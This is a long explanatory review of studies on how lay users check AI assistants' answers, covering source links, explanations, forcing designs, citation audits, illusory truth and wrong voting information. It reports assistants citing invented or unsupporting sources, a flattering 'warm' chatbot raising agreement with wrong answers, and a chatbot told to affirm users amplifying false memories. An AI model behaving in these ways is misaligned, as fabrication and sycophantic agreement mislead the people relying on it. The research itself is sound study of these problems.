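Sources helped people more than explanations did in Kim and colleagues' experiment. They increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people gave the right final answer 37% of the time if they had opened a source and 24% if they had not, though more careful people may have been more likely to click. The links in the experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Some participants said that merely seeing links made an answer more credible,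 which could mislead them when the cited page doesn't support the claim.

### Hearing both sides

Palod and colleagues conclude that presenting arguments both for and against an answer is the only type of explanation that helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. There is good reason to expect some benefit, because readers can compare the two arguments, and the case for a true answer should often be stronger than the case against it.

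The figures are less clear than the conclusion. People who saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, but those who saw the full reasoning trace were just as accurate overall. People who saw summaries also accepted more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. The groups were too small to show which type of explanation works best.

The paper also argues that one-sided explanations and reasoning traces increase "false trust", which it defines as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. By that definition, false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47%, compared with 44% with one-sided arguments, 42% with reasoning traces and 41% with arguments for both sides. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers from 54% to 58%, but they raised acceptance of right answers by more. The results are better evidence that one-sided arguments persuade people than that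 they make their judgment worse.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

Another approach is to use what psychologists call cognitive forcing functions, designs that make people think before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replaced it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI correctly identified the highest-carbohydrate ingredient 75% of the time.

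In the first forcing design, participants made their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise it. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. The comparison designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of them also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was uncertain.

When the AI was wrong, people using the forcing designs followed its choice of ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. They found the correct ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for the people who saw the suggestion immediately. People who answered the same questions without AI found it 49% of the time.

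Across all questions, however, the forcing designs barely improved on immediate suggestions. People found the correct ingredient 57% of the time with forcing, 56% with immediate suggestions and 42% without AI. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, which should have raised overall accuracy by nearly five points. Overall accuracy rose by only one point, which implies that it fell by about five points on the questions where the AI was right. Like the hedges, forcing also made people doubt some correct advice.

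Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and people who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when its suggestions were wrong. People may therefore prefer not to use a design that protects them. The benefits were also uneven. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking completed the whole task correctly 11% of the time with forcing, up from 2%. For other people, the figure rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at the simpler task of finding the ingredient.

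The three forcing designs did not differ reliably, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting. Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence in psychiatry. The designs did especially poorly with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

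Deciding first probably helps most when the user knows something relevant. A person who has shopped for used cars can write down a fair price before asking an assistant and will notice if its estimate is far off. The user with the parking ticket has little idea when the deadline is, so a guess would give her little reason to doubt a wrong answer.

### Warnings

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) describes an experiment in which 400 people answered logic and visual estimation questions on their own, then saw a language model's advice and answered again. The advice came with a disclaimer about reliance, with its uncertain parts highlighted, or with the answer left implicit. These interventions reduced overreliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, which also requires people to accept good advice. In some cases, people became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting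 advice.

Warnings can also lose their effect through repetition. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles that people give language models in decisions, mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians, the tendency to ignore alerts after seeing too many. A standing notice that AI can make mistakes seems especially prone to this. It may make users more cautious in general, but it doesn't help them decide which answers to check, because it appears under right and wrong answers alike.

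## When do people check an answer, and does checking help?

The hedges that Kim and colleagues tested helped people partly by leading them to look elsewhere. How many wrong answers a user catches this way depends on how many of them she checks and how often a check exposes the mistake:

share of wrong answers caught = share checked × share of those checks that expose the error

If a user gets 20 wrong answers from an assistant, checks half of them, and finds the error in half of those checks, she catches 5 wrong answers and misses 15. She also spends time checking correct answers, and may reject one because of a misleading web page.

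### What people say they do

In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used an AI assistant at least once a month. Of these, 94.7% said they checked answers some but not all of the time, while 39 people said they never checked and 14 said they always did. The middle group could include anyone from a person who checks one answer in fifty to a person who checks forty-nine.

Respondents most often checked answers by looking for more information online, reviewing the AI's sources, and seeing what other people had said about the topic online. They least often compared several chatbots or asked the chatbot how confident it was. Respondents could give more than one reason for checking: 58.5% wanted accurate information for themselves, 52.2% wanted to be sure before sharing it, 39.8% were testing the AI, and 38.9% checked when the subject was important.

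On average, respondents leaned towards agreeing that they often double-checked answers (3.41 on a five-point scale). They were close to neutral on whether they checked only when the information seemed obviously false (3.12). Effort probably also affects whether people check. One woman Warren and colleagues interviewed said she would probably not check a source when in a rush, because it meant "extra work".

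The Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation, asked 53 people in India and the United States to share their screens and show how they used chatbots (*Chatbots for News Report January 2026*, 2026). All of them used a chatbot at least weekly and followed the news. According to CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, interviewees usually checked an answer because it contradicted what they already believed or because a mistake would have serious consequences. People asking about their legal rights, for example, confirmed the answer on a government or law-firm website. Many others took the presence of links as a sign of accuracy. One American saw no need to check an answer because "you can always double check if you want to".

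Comparing two chatbots was the interviewees' most common way to check an answer, but it was among the least common in the survey. CNTI chose its interviewees for variety and warns against estimating frequencies from them, so the survey is the better guide to how common each method is.

Checking more when the stakes are high makes sense, but surprise is a good reason to check only if the user's own beliefs are accurate. Suppose a user vaguely remembers that people have 30 days to contest a parking ticket, when the real limit is 21. She won't check if the assistant also says 30, but she will if it correctly says 21. Several of CNTI's interviewees did catch out-of-date answers, such as last year's football schedule, but they already knew the subject well.

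### What people did

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded what people did rather than asking them to recall it. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. Three answers were right and three wrong, in random order. Participants could send the chatbot more messages, click a button that searched Google for the question, or use any other website or AI tool. A browser extension logged the pages they opened.

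One question was which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, from a 2001 study. The chatbot wrongly answered Asian elephants, the subject of a more famous study from 2006.

Most participants checked either all six answers or none. 82 people opened at least one ordinary web page (not an AI tool or AI summary) for every question, 63 never opened one, and 54 opened pages for only some questions. Yet when asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 participants described checking only under certain conditions. Some of them may have felt that all six questions met their conditions, or that none did.

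The correctness of the chatbot's answer had no detectable effect on whether participants checked it by opening an ordinary page (p = .922), opening an AI page (p = .592) or sending the chatbot a message (p = .408). The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when p is below .05. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) likewise describes an experiment in which people checked right and wrong answers at similar rates, except when certain marks of uncertainty drew their attention to the wrong ones.

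Trust in chatbots was a much better predictor of checking. People whose trust was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between two people, had about 93% lower odds of opening an ordinary page. So the people who checked most were those who already distrusted chatbots, and they checked right answers as readily as wrong ones.

The chatbot had instructions to link to its sources, and the researchers made sure the links in its initial answers worked. But only 1% of the ordinary pages participants opened came from those links. People who checked an answer nearly always found their own pages, so they saw evidence the chatbot had not selected but didn't learn whether the linked page supported the answer.

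People probably check less in everyday life than they did in the study. Most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension. The researchers also excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes. This was a reasonable way to remove careless participants, but it may also have excluded some of the people who rely on chatbots most.

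### Who got the answers right

The coefficients in Yazan and colleagues' statistical model imply that, on a question of average difficulty, a typical participant had about a 70% chance of answering correctly when the chatbot was right and about a 23% chance when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from choosing at random among the four options. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it doesn't show how well people would have done by searching alone.

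The table shows how different factors were related to participants' answers, with the model's coefficients converted to odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and a value of 2 means the odds double. The warmth row compares the warm chatbot with the neutral one. Every other row shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase. Bold marks estimates with p below .05.

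| Factor | Correct when the chatbot was right | Correct when the chatbot was wrong | Agreed with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots | **1.72** | **0.69** | **2.03** |
| Familiarity with the topic | **1.42** | **0.64** | **1.52** |
| Belief that the question was hard for the chatbot | **0.21** | **2.48** | **0.15** |
| Confidence in one's own answer | 1.06 | **1.46** | **0.75** |
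| Knowledge of AI terms | 0.86 | **1.51** | 0.86 |
| Number of other AI pages opened | **1.70** | 1.12 | 0.85 |
| Number of ordinary pages opened | 0.87 | 1.08 | 1.12 |
| Warm chatbot | 1.93 | 0.75 | **2.05** |

Trust and familiarity made people more likely to accept the chatbot's answers regardless of quality, which helped them when the chatbot was right and hurt them when it was wrong. The familiarity result fits Steyvers and colleagues' finding that people who feel knowledgeable about a topic are no better at spotting a model's errors.

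Believing that a question was hard for the chatbot had the opposite pattern and the largest effects. But participants rated this difficulty after they had answered. Someone who had just rejected the chatbot's answer had a reason to call the question hard, so disagreeing may have partly caused the rating rather than resulted from it.

People who rated themselves more familiar with AI terms such as "token" and "hallucination" did better when the chatbot was wrong and not reliably worse when it was right. They did not check more often, so Yazan and colleagues suggest that they were better at judging what they found. But these people may also differ in other ways, so the experiment doesn't show that learning the terms would help.

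### The warm chatbot

The researchers created the warm answers by having a chatbot rewrite the neutral ones with emotional language and emojis. Each warm answer began with "Amazing question!" and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, so even the neutral chatbot seemed fairly warm.

In the statistical model, a typical participant had about a 35% chance of agreeing with a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot and a 53% chance with the warm one (p = .030). The estimate of this difference is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1 to 3.9 times the odds of agreeing with the neutral chatbot.

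The estimated effect of warmth was almost as large when the chatbot was right (1.93, p = .057) as when it was wrong (2.05), though Yazan and colleagues stress that only the latter was significant. The data therefore fit a simpler account, in which warmth makes people somewhat more likely to agree with whatever the chatbot tells them.

Warmth did not significantly lower accuracy when the chatbot was wrong (p = .347), possibly because each question had three wrong options, so some people who agreed with the warm chatbot might otherwise have chosen a different wrong answer. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a drop. Warmth had no significant effect on checking. Only seven participants mentioned warmth when explaining their decisions, and four of those counted it against the chatbot. One wrote that the chatbot "was frequently incorrect despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic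 demeanor".

### Does consulting another AI help?

Yazan and colleagues conclude that consulting additional AI sources predicts higher accuracy, and they suggest it as an alternative to web search. These sources included other chatbots and search engines' AI summaries. Across all the questions, the number of AI pages a person opened predicted accuracy (coefficient 0.20, p = .008).

A second opinion had a clear benefit only when the chatbot was right (coefficient 0.53, p = .019). When the chatbot was wrong, which is when users most need a second opinion, there was no clear benefit (coefficient 0.11, p = .329). However, the two coefficients are too imprecise to establish that the benefit differs between the two cases.

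Participants also chose whether to consult another AI, so those who did may simply have been more careful or more skilled. Yazan and colleagues tested this by separating differences between people from differences within each person. People who opened more AI pages overall were more accurate (coefficient 0.29, p < .001). But the same person was no more accurate on questions where they opened more AI pages than usual (coefficient 0.00, p = .978). If opening extra pages had improved their answers, they should have done better on those questions.

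The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect users to catch more errors by asking a second AI, which may make the same mistake. A stronger test would randomly assign whether people consult a second AI.

### Why searching can fail

The number of ordinary web pages that participants opened did not predict accuracy either. This may be partly because page count is a poor measure of checking, since someone who struggles to find a reliable page may open more pages than someone who finds one immediately.

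The wrong answers were also unusually hard to detect by searching. For each question, Yazan and colleagues had the chatbot give the most common misleading answer they found in search results, so participants who searched could easily find a page that agreed with it. Many participants said they looked for agreement between sources, but the researchers think they often accepted a single matching page as confirmation. Searching would probably help more on questions where most pages are right.

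Searching can even make people more likely to believe something false. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which Americans judged recent news articles that professional fact-checkers also judged. In two experiments, only one of two groups was told to search online before judging. In the other three, the same people judged an article before and after searching.

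The table gives the changes in percentage points. The last column is an estimate, from the earlier formula, of how searching changed a reader's chance of picking the true article from a pair with one true and one false.

| Experiment | True articles rated true | False articles rated true | Chance of picking the true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups | +7.2 | +5.7 | +0.8 |
| 2. Before and after searching | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.5 |
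| 3. The same articles, 3 to 6 months later | +4.7 | +6.6 | −1.0 |
| 4. Articles about COVID-19 | +3.0 | +6.7 | −1.9 |
| 5. Separate groups, with browser tracking | +15.0 | +10.7 | +2.2 |

Searching raised belief in false articles in every experiment. It also tended to raise belief in true ones, though the increases in experiments 2 and 4 could be due to chance. Because the two effects were similar in size, people who searched believed more of what they read but were hardly better at telling true from false. In experiment 2, 17.6% of those who had correctly rejected a false article believed it after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had believed one rejected it.

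Experiment 5 suggests that searching increased belief in false articles because it turned up unreliable sites. When people searched for information about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site in the results, compared with 15% for true articles. The increase in false belief appeared among people whose results included a substantial share of unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. Because the researchers did not assign search results at random, this comparison doesn't prove that the unreliable sites caused the increase.

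Search terms seem to matter too. When people pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches containing that phrase returned at least one unreliable site 63% of the time, while searches that used "famine" without "engineered" never did. Aslett and colleagues call a gap in reliable coverage a "data void". Someone who pastes an assistant's wording into a search engine might have a similar problem if that wording appears only on pages that repeat the same error.

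The risk is probably smaller for everyday questions, since a town's parking rules usually have an official page, while fresh false news may have no reliable coverage yet. Searching has also reduced false belief in at least one study. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched online, and their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They had already found the videos rather unconvincing, which may have led them to search more critically.

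People check answers better when they have the right source. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check AI-generated facts about three articles on threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group received the full article, another the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third an explanation written by a language model. The group with the paragraphs was about as accurate as the group with the full article, and faster. The group with the AI explanation was also fast but caught fewer errors. The full article may have been safer for more complex facts, though Irons and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary.

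### Watching people check

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI assistants. The students hovered over or clicked on fewer than 25% of each assistant's references. The rates were highest for ChatGPT, where they hovered over about 22% and clicked on about 12%. They mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, including for some assistants whose references were poor.

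Putting search results beside the answer does not necessarily solve this. In *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, Huang and Hong had 15 young adults judge 30 ChatGPT answers about Alzheimer's disease, 28 of which were right. The participants judged each answer first on its own and later with ten Google results beside it. With the results, they accepted 77% of the right answers, up from 70%, but they also accepted an average of 1.47 of the two wrong answers, up from 1.00. Their time per answer rose from 39 to 82 seconds.

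By the earlier formula, their chance of picking the right answer from a pair fell from about 60% to 52%. That drop is only suggestive because it is based on two wrong answers and 15 people, and the increase in wrong answers accepted narrowly missed significance (p = .052). People who followed more links tended to do better, which suggests that part of the problem was that people read the results superficially.

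Academics check sources as part of their job, but they had some of the same difficulties. For *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 researchers think aloud as they used AI on their own work. The researchers often checked an answer because they knew the subject. One noticed that a summary had merged two items from a list, and others became suspicious when the wording didn't sound like the original author's. When they didn't know a paper, which is nearly always a lay user's situation, they often accepted its summary unchecked.

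One successful check could make a participant stop checking. A researcher who had previously received inaccurate quotations looked up one of four quotations, found it in the paper and did not check the other three. If each quotation independently has an 80% chance of being accurate, the chance that the other three are all accurate is still only about 51% (0.8³) after the first is found to be accurate.

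Some checks failed even though the researchers put effort into them. Links led to the wrong page, and one participant asked for sources three times and received invented references. Searching a paper for the chatbot's exact words found nothing when the chatbot had rephrased the original. Another participant discarded a paper because a search tool had wrongly labelled it a systematic review.

Six of the researchers put off checking until they needed the information for their own work, such as a thesis. Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that they may never reach that point. Someone contesting a parking ticket does reach it, just before she sends the form, but if the assistant gave her too late a date, the real deadline may already have passed.

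## What does a citation prove?

Many assistants put links beside their answers, which seems to save users from having to find a page themselves. Suppose an assistant tells the user with the parking ticket that she has 28 days to contest it, and links to a page. The link justifies relying on the answer only if the page exists, gives the limit as 28 days, comes from someone who knows the rule, and describes the rule that now applies in her town. If any condition fails, the answer could still be right, but the citation gives her little reason to think so.

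### Four ways a citation can fail

Models sometimes cite sources that don't exist. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, collected nine answers from Google's AI search in January 2024. Two of them, on policies to fight inflation and on how often adults need vaccines, contained hallucinated references. This failure is often the easiest to notice, because the link doesn't open or a search for the title finds nothing. But real pages also move or disappear, so a dead link doesn't prove the model invented the source.

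A cited page may be real but not support the claim, meaning that it does not say what the answer says. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) examines the summaries that Google places above its search results. One summary stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but a page it cited said that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering lunar orbit. A reader who skimmed that page would see that it was about the right mission and might miss the contradiction.

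A cited page can also support a claim but be unreliable. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) asked four assistants about false claims on topics including the war in Ukraine. The answers about the war cited around 130 disinformation sources, and about three-quarters of them had ties to Russian propaganda outlets. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reports a similar problem in July 2026.

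A reliable page may also be out of date or about a different case. One of the Google summaries said that the 2026 Oscars ceremony would end at around 10:30 p.m., but the cited page that gave this time was about the 2025 ceremony. Xu and colleagues classed this claim as "vague" and counted it as supported, so an answer can pass an audit of support while using the previous year's information. No audit can check whether a page fits the user's own case, because only the user knows details such as which town issued her ticket.

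### How often cited pages support the answers

Vykopal and colleagues tested the assistants in the second half of 2025, using 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked. They put each claim to each assistant in six wordings, three from a user trying to verify the claim and three from a user who believed it. A language model then split the answers into factual statements and judged whether the cited pages supported each one. The researchers took most of their credibility ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that rates news outlets, and left unrated sites out of the percentages.

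| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Perplexity | Qwen Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements supported by a cited page | 82.8% | 84.5% | 86.0% | 74.1% |
| Citations of credible sources | 75.2% | 71.4% | 86.3% | 80.0% |
| Citations of non-credible sources | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Average number of sources per chat | 14 | 20 | 6 | 8 |
| Chats citing a disinformation site | 14% | 15% | 3.5% | 4% |

GPT-5 had the second-highest rate of support but the lowest share of credible sources, so an assistant can follow its sources closely without choosing them well. Citing more sources also makes it more likely that at least one is bad. Only about 2% of GPT-5's rated sources were non-credible, but 15% of its chats cited at least one disinformation site.

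GPT-5 switched to a "thinking" mode in 58 of its 600 chats. The share of credible sources was 86% in those chats and 70% in the others. Because the model determined when to switch, differences in the questions may account for some of the gap.

From 13 March to 21 April 2026, Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending Google searches in the United States, mostly about sports and entertainment, and received 7,583 AI Overviews. A language model compared 98,020 claims from the overviews with the cited pages and judged 89.0% supported. It judged that another 7.0% appeared on no cited page, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and 1.4% concerned points on which the cited pages disagreed.

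The cited pages didn't support 11% of the claims. An overview contained about 13 claims on average, and 58% of overviews had at least one unsupported claim. If unsupported claims had been scattered at random, about 78% of overviews (1 − 0.89¹³) would have had at least one, so they must have clustered in some overviews.

The true rate of unsupported claims may be lower than 11%. Xu and colleagues did not read cited pages on social media and video sites. If all of those pages supported the claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages had also often changed before the researchers read them, which made correct forecasts look unsupported.

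A later audit of the same product found much less support. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent Google 3,611 health questions between 16 and 18 September 2026. A program classified 47.1% of the cited statements it could check as supported. Because the program was stricter than human coders, the researchers corrected the estimate to 56.7% (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after her child bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which was not on any of the cited pages.

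The subject of the questions doesn't explain the gap between the two audits. Xu and colleagues found 94.8% support in their health category, though it contained only 74 overviews. Agnoli and colleagues offer their harder questions as an explanation, but in their data support fell only from 52.2% for the least complex questions to 46.3% for the most complex.

Differences in method probably matter more. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited in the overview, while Agnoli and colleagues compared each statement with its own citations. The two teams also used different AI judges. But a strict AI judge can't be the whole explanation, because Agnoli and colleagues' human coders found support for only 67% of a sample of 100 statements. Google may also have changed the system between spring and September.

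A joint study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, published in October 2025, found significant issues in 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news and sourcing problems in 31%, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). These are shares of answers, so they are more comparable to the 58% of overviews with an unsupported claim than to the 11% of claims. But they still measure something different, because an unsupported detail is not necessarily a significant issue.

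Both Google audits suggest that a user who reads only the first few ordinary search results will find sources about as good as the overview's, or slightly better. Xu and colleagues scored websites for credibility from 0 to 1. The overviews' sources averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the full first page of results, but the top three results scored slightly higher than the overviews' sources. Agnoli and colleagues compared overviews with the top five results, which did slightly better on four of six measures of quality.

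### Are answers with better support more accurate?

Agnoli and colleagues took their questions from the HealthBench collection, which includes grading criteria written by physicians. They had a language model grade each overview against these criteria and found no relation between an overview's score and the share of its statements that the cited pages supported. Overviews with citations earned 39.2% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, compared with 40.4% for those without.

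In this audit, users therefore couldn't judge how good an answer was by whether it had citations. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the system may write from the model's memory and then look for matching pages, or that the pages may be out of date. They can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

The result doesn't show that unsupported statements are as likely to be true as supported ones. Of the accuracy points that overviews lost, 89% were for leaving something out and only 11% for stating something wrong. Comparing a statement with a page cannot reveal what an overview omitted. An overview about a drug could copy every sentence correctly from its sources and still leave out the warning that matters to the patient.

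### What links do to belief

Li and Aral tested the effect of links on 4,927 US adults in March and April 2024. Each person rated nine answers from Google's AI search on topics such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. One group of 785 people saw the answers with links, and a comparison group saw the same text without them. The links made people trust the answers more and made them more willing to share them.

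The researchers randomly assigned broken, invalid or hallucinated references to some of the answers with links. These answers gained as much trust as the ones with valid links. But the researchers usually replaced only one reference per answer and left the others intact, so the experiment doesn't show that people would trust an answer just as much if all its sources were invented.

Links raised trust more among people without a college degree. The effect also varied by topic and was statistically significant for only three of the nine topics: inflation policy, civilian oversight of the police, and jobs replaced by AI.

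Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested citations that had nothing to do with the answer. In March 2024, 303 people each asked a website ten questions of their own and got short answers from ChatGPT. The answers had zero, one or five citations, shown as small numbers that revealed a web address when the participant hovered over them. Some people saw relevant addresses, while others saw addresses drawn at random from earlier participants' questions.

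Average trust was 7.73 out of 10 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Ding and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that even random citations raised trust. In their statistical model, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by only about 0.13, and they report no test of whether the 0.13 differs from zero. The model also treats ten ratings by one person as if they came from ten people, which makes its estimates look more precise than they are.

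Participants also gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. Checking may have exposed poor sources, or people may have checked the answers they already doubted. The second explanation fits the data better, because people who found random addresses did not trust the chatbot less on later questions.

People seem to notice whether a source matches the answer when they open it and compare the two. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park), a pilot study with six participants, found that people who had opened the source adopted 58% of answers that matched it and 16% of those that did not. The mostly accurate links in Kim and colleagues' experiment also helped people reject wrong answers.

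### How often people open the links

*Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that about one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Measured rates vary, partly because researchers count different things. Ding and colleagues' participants hovered over a citation in 9.8% of the answers that had one. Even if they had then read all of those pages carefully, they would have left about nine in ten cited answers unchecked. A web address can show that a source is irrelevant or comes from an unfamiliar site, but not whether the page supports the answer.

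Showing more citations led more people to check them. Of the participants who saw five citations per answer, 58% checked at least one during the experiment, compared with 25% of those who saw one.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in two experiments by Kim and colleagues opened at least one source 22% to 28% of the time when answering difficult factual questions, but only about 7% when answering medical ones. The 1% from Yazan and colleagues' experiment isn't comparable because it is a share of pages opened.

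AI answers also lead people to visit fewer other pages. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which Google's AI overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38%.

### Does putting the evidence beside the claim help?

Following a link takes effort, so an assistant might do better to show the evidence directly. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues tried this with 208 people in an experiment published in January 2026. Each person saw eight claims, for example that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI system judged each claim true or false and stated how certain it was. Half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants could read the two documents it had used by clicking on boxes in the same window. They then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

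In this experiment, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants opened documents far more often than people follow links, probably in part because opening a box takes little effort. But nobody in the experiment had to follow external links, so this compares different studies with different tasks. The participants' whole job was to check an AI's verdicts, with up to five minutes for each, and a person with a quick question at home may be less diligent.

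The researchers also varied the explanation. One group saw reasons for the verdict, and another saw reasons for the AI's level of certainty. Both explanations quoted passages from the documents. A third group saw only the verdict and level of certainty restated.

Quoting the relevant passages made people less likely to open the documents. Without quotations, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 57% of those who saw reasons for the verdict and 55% of those who saw reasons for the certainty. However, people said they had based about 60% of their decisions on the explanations. The quotations apparently got people to look at the relevant passage but partly replaced reading the rest of the documents.

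This did not noticeably harm their judgment. Across the groups, participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. By the earlier formula, they had a 69% chance of picking the right verdict from a pair, and the three groups differed by less than two percentage points. They did better than participants in Palod and colleagues' study, who had explanations but no documents. Because everyone in the newer experiment could open the evidence, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the documents and how much from easier questions.

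An accurate quotation can still appear to support a false claim if it leaves out the context. The windmill claim came from a meme that quoted only part of a passage. The full passage said that a badly placed windmill might never repay the energy used to build it, but one on a good site could do so in three years or less.

A quotation also doesn't show that its source is reliable. The researchers had removed the names of the sources and told participants to treat all the documents as reasonably reliable. Some participants tried to guess where a document came from by its format and language, and some found documents more credible because they contained statistics. If an assistant quoted "28 days" beside its answer about the parking ticket, the user could see that some page gives that limit, but she would still have to open the page to find out which town it was about and when it was last updated.

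## How can a lay user check an answer against the record?

The quickest check on an assistant's answer is the user's own memory. If she reads that she has 28 days to contest a parking ticket, she can ask herself, without leaving the chat, whether that sounds right. But reading an answer can affect what sounds right to her later, and talking with a chatbot can change what she remembers.

### Why memory is a poor check

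People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, although repetition adds no evidence. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* describes the usual experiment. Participants first read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know. Later they rate the truth of those statements and new ones, and the researchers compare the average ratings for the two groups of statements.

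In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) showed 608 people a set of statements, then asked them to rate the truth of repeated and new statements. The researchers collected ratings immediately, after a day, after a week and after a month. Repeated statements received an average truth rating of 4.52, compared with 4.14 for new ones, and were rated higher at all four intervals.

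Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another, and perceived truth rose with the number of repetitions. The usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth because true statements are often easy to process too. Knowledge only partly protects people from this effect. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, cite research in which repetition raised belief even in statements that contradicted what people already knew.

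These experiments did not use AI assistants, but the same thing could easily happen with one. Someone who asks about her parking ticket twice in a week may read "28 days" several times and take the number's familiarity as a sign that she knows the rule. The difference in Henderson and colleagues' experiment was only 0.38 points, so repetition won't make people believe just anything. It probably matters most when they have little other information to judge by, which is often why they asked an assistant.

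A chatbot can also alter a person's memory of something she saw herself. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), participants watched a video and then answered questions about it, some of them misleading. One group filled in a questionnaire, another answered a chatbot with a fixed script, and a third talked to a chatbot that used a language model to respond to each answer. When someone confirmed a false detail, this last chatbot told them they were correct and elaborated on it. Participants then answered 25 questions to test their memory. The language-model chatbot amplified false memories.

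The researchers had instructed that chatbot to agree with participants and reinforce their answers. The experiment therefore shows that an agreeable chatbot can affect a witness's memory, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary assistants do so. But people do ask assistants for help writing up events such as a car accident or an argument with a landlord. Notes written before the chat, or photographs taken at the time, are a better guide to what happened than a memory the user has since discussed with a chatbot.

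Assistants can also misstate what was said earlier in a conversation. If a user asks what the assistant told her yesterday about her deadline, the reply can be wrong. In a very long chat, the program may no longer send the earliest messages to the model. She can check the reply by scrolling up and reading the transcript.

### How often voting answers are wrong

Voting rules are good practice for checking an answer because somebody nearly always keeps a record of them. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) explains why that record is usually the state's election website. The office that publishes a registration deadline also administers it, so a change appears there first.

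Several groups tested assistants on questions about voting before the US elections of 3 November 2026. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The testers used Google's autocomplete suggestions, word for word, as their questions. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of October's answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and that 5.9% could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

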